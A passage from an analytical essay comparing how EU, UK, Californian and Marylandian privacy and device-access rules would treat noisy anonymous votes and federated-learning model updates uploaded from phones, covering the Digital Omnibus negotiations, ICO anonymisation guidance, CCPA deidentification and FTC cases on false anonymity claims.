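Under the Commission's Article 88a, companies would still have needed consent to store personal data on someone's device or access personal data already there. The Commission kept the two existing exemptions and added two more, for keeping a service or device secure and for measuring the audience of an online service.

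Article 88a covered only personal data, so the old rule in the ePrivacy Directive would have continued to apply to information that is not personal data and does not lead to the processing of any. Truly anonymous information would therefore have stayed under the stricter rule while some personal data gained exemptions.

Suppose two news sites want to count their readers. One compiles statistics from a unique number stored in each reader's browser, and that number is personal data. The other has each browser record only whether it has been counted that day and send an anonymous "yes" through an independent relay. Under the Commission's plan, the first site could have used the new exemption from consent. The second would have needed consent unless national law excused it, as French law does for some audience statistics. To qualify for the exemption, it might have had to argue that its data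 was personal.

This flaw would have mattered less for phone polls and keyboard training. Both use personal data stored on the phone, so Article 88a would probably have applied and required consent, since neither fits any of its exemptions. If a court instead decided that the emails on a phone weren't personal data for a company that can't read them, the old rule would have applied, which also requires consent.

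The Council's version removes the flaw. Its negotiators deleted Article 88a and kept a single rule in the ePrivacy Directive for all information, personal or not. Cornelißen lists six purposes that would not need consent:

- transmitting a communication
- providing a service that the user has explicitly requested, including its functions
- measuring the provider's own audience, using anonymous totals
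- measuring the audience of media services, using pseudonymised data
- keeping the service or device secure
- measuring ads that match the content on the page, without profiling or data from other sites

Firefox's ad measurement would not have qualified under the last of these, because it connected an ad on one site with a purchase on another. The exemption depends on where the data comes from, regardless of how well the design hides it.

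The Council's text would also make refusing easier by requiring a single-click option and barring companies from asking again for the same purpose for at least four months. The Commission had proposed six months. It had also proposed that websites follow a signal people could set once in their browser, but the Council removed this requirement. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes the signal as the only part of the package that civil society groups had welcomed.

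Industry groups also complain about consent fatigue, the tendency of people to click through requests without reading them. IAB Europe's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a joint statement with other associations, supports the Commission's aim of reducing it. The argument is somewhat persuasive for machine learning, because people who see fewer pointless banners may pay more attention to a request to train a model on their messages.

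### Whether improving an AI feature counts as measuring an audience

The exemption for audience measurement comes closest to covering noisy votes, because it also concerns totals. Under the Council's June draft, the exemption is for learning how people use an online service and how well the service performs, in an "instantly anonymised, aggregated and general manner". The company may not use the original personal data for anything else or combine it with data from other services.

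| What the company wants to learn | Does the exemption cover it? |
|---|---|
| How many people opened the emoji menu this week | Probably, if a keyboard counts as an online service |
| Which Genmoji descriptions are popular | Doubtful, because Apple uses the answer to test its models |
| Which synthetic emails resemble people's real mail | No, because this concerns what is in their mail |
| How a model should change to predict people's typing | No, because the result is a model and not a usage statistic |

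Apple's case is strongest for the Genmoji poll, because typing descriptions is part of using the feature. The June draft restricts reuse of the original personal data but allows companies to share the anonymous totals with others. Apple could therefore argue that it may count the descriptions and then use the totals for any purpose, including testing a model.

That argument probably fails if Apple plans from the start to use the totals for testing. The exemption covers access to the device for measuring an audience and, according to Cornelißen, for no other purpose. It is also unclear whether a feature that runs on the phone is an online service. Apple asks for consent anyway, so whether the exemption applies matters more to companies that poll phones by default.

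The exemption for requested services doesn't help much either. The June draft extends it to functions that a requested service needs, such as remembering a language setting, but a keyboard can make suggestions without using its owner's phone to help train a shared model.

The Council's text would therefore still require consent for a noisy vote about emails and for a model update, no matter how much noise the phone adds. Neither the Commission nor the Council has proposed a general exemption for uploads that reveal only totals.

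### Legitimate interest for AI

The EDPB accepted in 2024 that companies can sometimes rely on legitimate interest to train AI. The Commission's proposed Article 88c would have stated in the GDPR itself that companies may, where appropriate, process personal data on this basis to develop and operate AI. The Council kept the idea in its Article 88bis.

For a keyboard company, this mainly settles whether improving a model is a legitimate interest. The company would still have to show that it needs people's messages and that those people's rights don't outweigh its interest. Masks and noise would help with the second requirement, because the Commission's recitals list state-of-the-art privacy techniques among the safeguards to consider.

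The Commission also listed an unconditional right to object, which would have let people stop the training without giving a reason. The Council's article refers instead to the existing right in Article 21, which depends on a person's situation.

Article 88bis would not remove the need for consent to a model update. According to a recital in the June draft, a company can't rely on legitimate interest where another EU or national law explicitly requires consent, and the device-access rule generally does. A default setting like Gboard's would therefore remain hard to defend in the EU.

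The new article would therefore add to the advantage that the device-access rule already gives companies that collect data. A note-taking app that stores customers' notes on its own servers would have a stronger case for training on them without consent, while an app that leaves the notes on customers' phones and collects only masked updates would still need consent.

The Council's text would also relax the rules on sensitive data, under which software that reads people's messages may currently need explicit consent. A new exception would let a company developing AI process such data if it turns up incidentally and the company has tried to avoid it. The company would have to remove any sensitive data it identified. If removal were impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from others.

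On a phone, the company's software would have to do this filtering, since the company can't see the messages. The software might skip emails from hospitals, for example. If it filtered well, the company might no longer need explicit consent under the GDPR, but it would still need ordinary consent under the device-access rule.

The campaign group noyb opposes Article 88bis. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's founder Max Schrems calls the article a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that companies could use decades of personal data, including chats and social media posts, without asking, and that this would mostly benefit large American companies, which have the most data and capital. It considers the Council's safeguards empty because the articles they refer to would apply anyway.

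noyb goes too far in describing such processing as automatically lawful. Cornelißen points out that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, and the June draft preserves the GDPR's other principles, which include purpose limitation. But noyb has a point about the safeguards. Under the Council's version, people who never agreed to the training would have to find out about it and then give grounds for objecting.

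Supporters of the article say it would end a legal dispute over a common practice, since many AI developers already rely on legitimate interest. In its recitals, the Commission adds that AI training can benefit the public, for example by reducing bias or making services more accessible. Some lawyers who advise companies are less enthusiastic. White mentions an article by Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, who thinks the Commission's original proposals on AI training create more problems than they solve.

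### The state of the negotiations

The Council took longer than planned. In June 2026, Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), and another attempt to reach agreement failed on 7 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final mandate, Rudl reports. Germany's main complaint was about trade-secret protection, a separate part of the package.

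Parliament has not adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and ePrivacy, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts 248 from the centre-right European People's Party that would weaken privacy.

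Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. The EU's heads of government had asked for an agreement by the end of 2026. Ireland was supposed to lead the talks, but its term chairing the Council's meetings ends on 31 December, so Lithuania will probably have to start them.

The changes would also take effect at different times. Changes to the GDPR apply directly in every member state. The device-access rule is in a directive, so each country would have to write the new exemptions into its own law. The Council would allow 24 months for this. Even if Parliament and the Council agreed by the summer of 2027, people in some countries might not see fewer consent requests until 2029.

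## The same uploads under British and American law

Since February 2026, Britain has let companies gather some statistics from people's devices without consent, as long as people can object. The EU is still negotiating this change and others. The privacy laws of California and Maryland have no device-access rule. They depend more on what a company promises and, in Maryland, on what the customer has asked for.

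Suppose a keyboard company wants two uploads from each phone. One is a noisy vote on whether the owner's messages contain a certain phrase. This vote carries no identifier and travels through an independent relay. The other is a model update that the phone computes from the same messages, and the company's server can read this update.

### The motivated intruder

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its version, the UK GDPR. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced it until 30 September 2026, when a new body, the Information Commission, took over (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

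Under the ICO's guidance on anonymisation, adopted in March 2025, information is anonymous if the chance of identifying anyone is "sufficiently remote". To judge this, a company has to imagine a "motivated intruder" who wants to find out whom the data describes. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know the person described. The intruder may also use AI chatbots. The ICO's examples include journalists, stalkers, estranged partners and researchers who want to expose weak anonymisation. If the data is valuable enough, the company must also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law.

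An intruder who obtained the noisy vote would learn only that some phone had answered yes, and would have nothing to search for. Guessing whose phone it was wouldn't be enough to identify anyone either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bike-sharing service publishes the approximate distance each bike has travelled. Somebody might guess that a keen cyclist they know used a certain bike, but many bikes have similar totals, so the guess identifies nobody. The vote is probably anonymous for the company, as it would be under the EU's test.

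A series of votes is riskier. Suppose the company runs 20 polls with 100 choices each at ε = 4 and can tell which votes came from the same phone. Suppose also that the estranged partner knows the owner's messages well enough to work out the true choice each time. At this ε, a phone reports its true choice 35.5% of the time, so about seven of its 20 votes will match those choices. If other people's choices are spread evenly, the chance that a given other phone matches seven or more times is roughly one in 1.5 billion. The partner could therefore pick the owner's record out of 10 million and read the phone's votes in later polls.

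The model update is harder to defend as anonymous. A reasonably competent person may not know how to recover a sentence from a list of gradients, so the company could argue that an ordinary intruder would fail. But private messages could attract a specialist, and the ICO warns in its guidance *Federated learning* that attackers can extract private information from updates. The company should therefore treat the update as personal data, as it should in the EU.

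If the company could trace its uploads to people, it would also have to protect the uploads from thieves who couldn't trace them. The Court of Appeal decided this in February 2026 in *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner*. Attackers had collected card numbers and expiry dates from the retailer DSG's systems, mostly without the cardholders' names. A lower tribunal accepted DSG's argument that it had no duty to guard this data against people who couldn't identify the cardholders. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument because DSG could identify the cardholders itself. The court pointed out that a ransomware attack can harm people even if the attacker doesn't know who they are.

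The ruling concerned an older law, the Data Protection Act 1998, but the court relied partly on *EDPS v SRB*, the EU judgment about the shareholders' comments. Under the same reasoning, a company that stores model updates under account numbers must secure them even against a thief who can't look the numbers up.

### Advice on federated learning

The ICO approves of federated learning for much the same reasons as the EU and Spanish supervisors. But it advises companies to combine it with differential privacy, encrypted connections, and either secure aggregation or homomorphic encryption.

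In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post for the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the ICO recommends applying the motivated-intruder test at every stage. For the keyboard company, this means asking what an intruder could learn from the update on the server, from the changes between versions of the model, and from the finished model. Secure aggregation helps only with the first, so the company needs to add noise to address the other two.

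The ICO doesn't say how much noise is enough. It calls differential privacy a way of measuring how much information a system reveals, not an anonymisation technique as such, and warns companies not to assume that using it makes their results anonymous. The ICO's advice is not a strict legal requirement. A company could leave out secure aggregation if it had assessed the risk and found it small, but it would be hard to show that the risk is small for updates computed from people's messages.

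The ICO's guidance says that federated learning with a central server requires a trusted third party. This fits phones badly, because a keyboard company may coordinate the training on its own server, as Google did, and users may want protection from that same company.

### Statistics without consent

Britain's device-access rule, regulation 6 of its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), generally requires consent, as the EU's does. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added an exception for statistics. A company can use it only if it meets all of these conditions:

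- It provides an online service, which can include an app.
- Its sole purpose is to collect statistics about how people use the service or app, in order to improve it.
- It shares the information only with parties that help it make those improvements.
- It explains the purpose clearly.
- It offers a simple, free way to object, and the person hasn't objected.

The ICO's *What are the exceptions?* allows a switch that is on by default, provided people can turn it off at any time. The company may collect information about individuals, but it must then turn this into totals and delete the original information. Examples include page visits, average scroll depth and comparisons of two versions of a page.

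A vote on whether someone opened the emoji menu this week fits these conditions well. Apple's Genmoji poll counts the descriptions people type into the feature so that Apple can improve it. Apple also has a better case for this poll here than under the EU Council's draft, because the British exception expressly covers statistics that a company collects to improve its service. Apple would still have to show that software running largely on a phone is an online service.

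It is less clear that the exception covers the vote about messages. If the owner typed the phrase, the company can argue that typing it counts as using the keyboard. If the software also searches messages the owner received, the vote concerns the content of someone's messages, which the exception doesn't cover. Apple's comparison of real emails with synthetic ones has the same problem.

For the model update, asking for consent is much safer than relying on the exception for statistical purposes, at least until a regulator or court accepts that the exception applies. British law defines statistical purposes as narrowly as the EU's GDPR does, and that definition excludes a model from which someone could extract messages. The ICO also describes the exception as "essentially for analytics purposes" and doesn't mention training models. The company could still reasonably argue that the words people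 type show how they use the keyboard, that a noisy sum of updates is a statistic, and that the purpose is to improve the service.

Another new exception lets a company adapt or improve how an app works on a person's device, again with a right to object. It might cover a keyboard that learns its owner's spelling. But improving the app on that device must be the sole purpose, so the exception is a poor fit for the model update, which improves the keyboard for everybody.

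Rijo (2026) reports in *Data (Use and Access) Act* that the maximum fine under PECR rose in February 2026 from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also lists purposes, such as preventing crime, for which the UK GDPR no longer requires a company to weigh its interests against people's rights, but improving a product isn't one of them.

Regulation 6, like the EU's rule, applies the same requirement however little an upload discloses. The ICO's *Our advice to government on potential changes to online advertising rules* (2026) acknowledges this problem, describing the regulation as a "one size fits all" approach that could be holding back more private forms of advertising. In May 2026, the ICO proposed that some low-risk uses, including aggregated measurement, should no longer need consent. According to Rijo, tracing a purchase to an advert on another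 website would still need it, so Firefox's abandoned system wouldn't have benefited. The government can add exceptions without a new Act, but it had not proposed any by November.

### California's deidentified information

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers information that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or household. It excludes "deidentified" information, which section 1798.140 of the state's Civil Code defines partly by what the data reveals and partly by how the company behaves. The data must be such that nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular person or link it to them. The company must also do three things:

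- take reasonable measures to keep it that way
- publicly commit to using the data only in deidentified form and not trying to re-identify anyone
- require every recipient, by contract, to follow the same rules

The company may still try to re-identify people to test whether its protections work, so it could run reconstruction attacks on its own uploads.

The untraceable vote can meet the technical part of this definition. But the company can't rely on the exclusion if it has published no commitment, or if it passes votes to an analytics firm without the required contract. It could still argue that the CCPA never covered a vote that nobody can link to a person or household. Publishing the commitment is safer and gives customers and regulators a specific promise to check. Under the EU's test, such a promise is only supporting evidence.

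A total over thousands of phones doesn't need the commitment, because the CCPA separately excludes aggregate information about a group from personal information, provided nobody can reasonably link it to a person, a household or a device. The model update is neither aggregate nor deidentified as long as the company can read it and recover messages from it.

In California, section 1798.100 also requires a company's collection and use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context. Under the state's regulations, whether a purpose qualifies depends on what people would reasonably expect. In one of the regulations' examples, someone who gives a fingerprint to unlock a phone probably expects the company to use it only for that. People who type a message may similarly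 expect the keyboard to correct their spelling, but not to use the message to train a product for everyone else. A clear and prominent explanation can change these expectations, but if the purpose still falls outside them, the company needs consent.

Under the CCPA, the contents of emails and text messages count as sensitive information unless the company is the intended recipient. People can tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information, but the company can still use it to maintain or improve its own service or device. A keyboard company could therefore argue that it doesn't have to let people opt out of training. People can also stop the company from selling their information, but that wouldn't stop the update.

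Whether the CCPA applies before anything leaves the phone is unsettled. The statute defines collecting to include "accessing" personal information by any means. Software that searches messages arguably accesses them for the company, though the company could reply that it never gains access itself.

### Maryland's limit on collection

Since April 2026, the Maryland Online Data Privacy Act has limited companies' collection of personal data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the customer has requested. In California, by contrast, a company can justify collection by disclosing a purpose that people would reasonably expect.

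That makes the readable model update difficult to justify, because the customer asked for a keyboard and the keyboard works without the upload. Consent may not solve the problem, because the rule on collection has no general exception for it. The company could offer a separate programme for improving the keyboard and argue that anyone who joins has requested that service. This argument is reasonable, but it would be weak if the company treated everyone who installed the keyboard as having joined.

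Collection of sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, must be strictly necessary for the requested service. An update computed from a person's messages could reveal both kinds of information.

Maryland also excludes deidentified data, on conditions much like California's. The untraceable vote can therefore fall outside the limit that the model update probably breaks. This gives companies a strong reason to add noise and remove identifiers, whereas the European and British device-access rules mostly do not.

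### False promises of anonymity

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers in any US state, so if a company calls its uploads anonymous, that claim must be true.

Hashing is a common way to get this wrong. It turns a phone number or account name into a string of characters that looks random, but the same input always gives the same string. The FTC's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) explains that companies can still use the string to track a person over time. The hash may also be easy to reverse. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that hashes a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds. If a keyboard company hashed the words people typed, they would be even easier to recover, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words takes almost no time to test.

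If the company labelled each noisy vote with a hashed account name, it could link all the votes from one phone, and the estranged partner's attack would work again.

The fertility app Premom said it would share only "non-identifiable data" with other companies, but the FTC alleged in a 2023 complaint that it shared advertising and device identifiers. These let the companies track individuals, infer who they were and link them to the use of a fertility app, according to the complaint. Premom's owner settled the case. The FTC had made a similar point in 2015 about Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers through their phones and hashed the phones' identifiers before storing them. Nomi settled charges that it had misled people about how they could opt out.

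The FTC's staff write in a blog post that data is anonymous only when it "can never be associated back to a person". Read literally, this is stricter than the ICO's test, and hardly any noisy vote would pass, since a small risk of linking it to a person always remains. But the post isn't a binding rule, and the cases it describes involved identifiers that companies could use to recognise people, which makes them very different from a single vote without an identifier.

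A statement can also mislead people without using the word "anonymous". If the FTC ever examined Google's assurance that federated learning doesn't send Google the text Gboard users type, the outcome would depend heavily on how ordinary users understood that assurance.

The table shows how these rules apply to the keyboard company's two uploads. The answers are interpretations, since no court or regulator has ruled on either upload.

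| Upload and law | Is it regulated? | Is consent needed? | Can the user opt out? | What must the company promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy vote, UK | By the device-access rule, but probably not as personal data | Yes, unless it only measures use of the service | Yes | No set promise, but it must explain the purpose |
| Model update, UK | Yes, by both sets of rules | Probably | Yes | No set promise, but it must explain the purpose |
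| Noisy vote, California | Not if deidentified | Not for the vote itself | No general right | Not to re-identify anyone, and to bind recipients by contract |
| Model update, California | Yes | If people wouldn't expect the training | Perhaps not | No set promise, but it must disclose the purpose |
| Noisy vote, Maryland | Not if deidentified | Not for the vote itself | No general right | Much the same as in California |
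| Model update, Maryland | Yes, and probably not allowed by default | Consent alone may not be enough | Only by not joining, if the company offers a separate programme | No set promise, but it must disclose the purpose |
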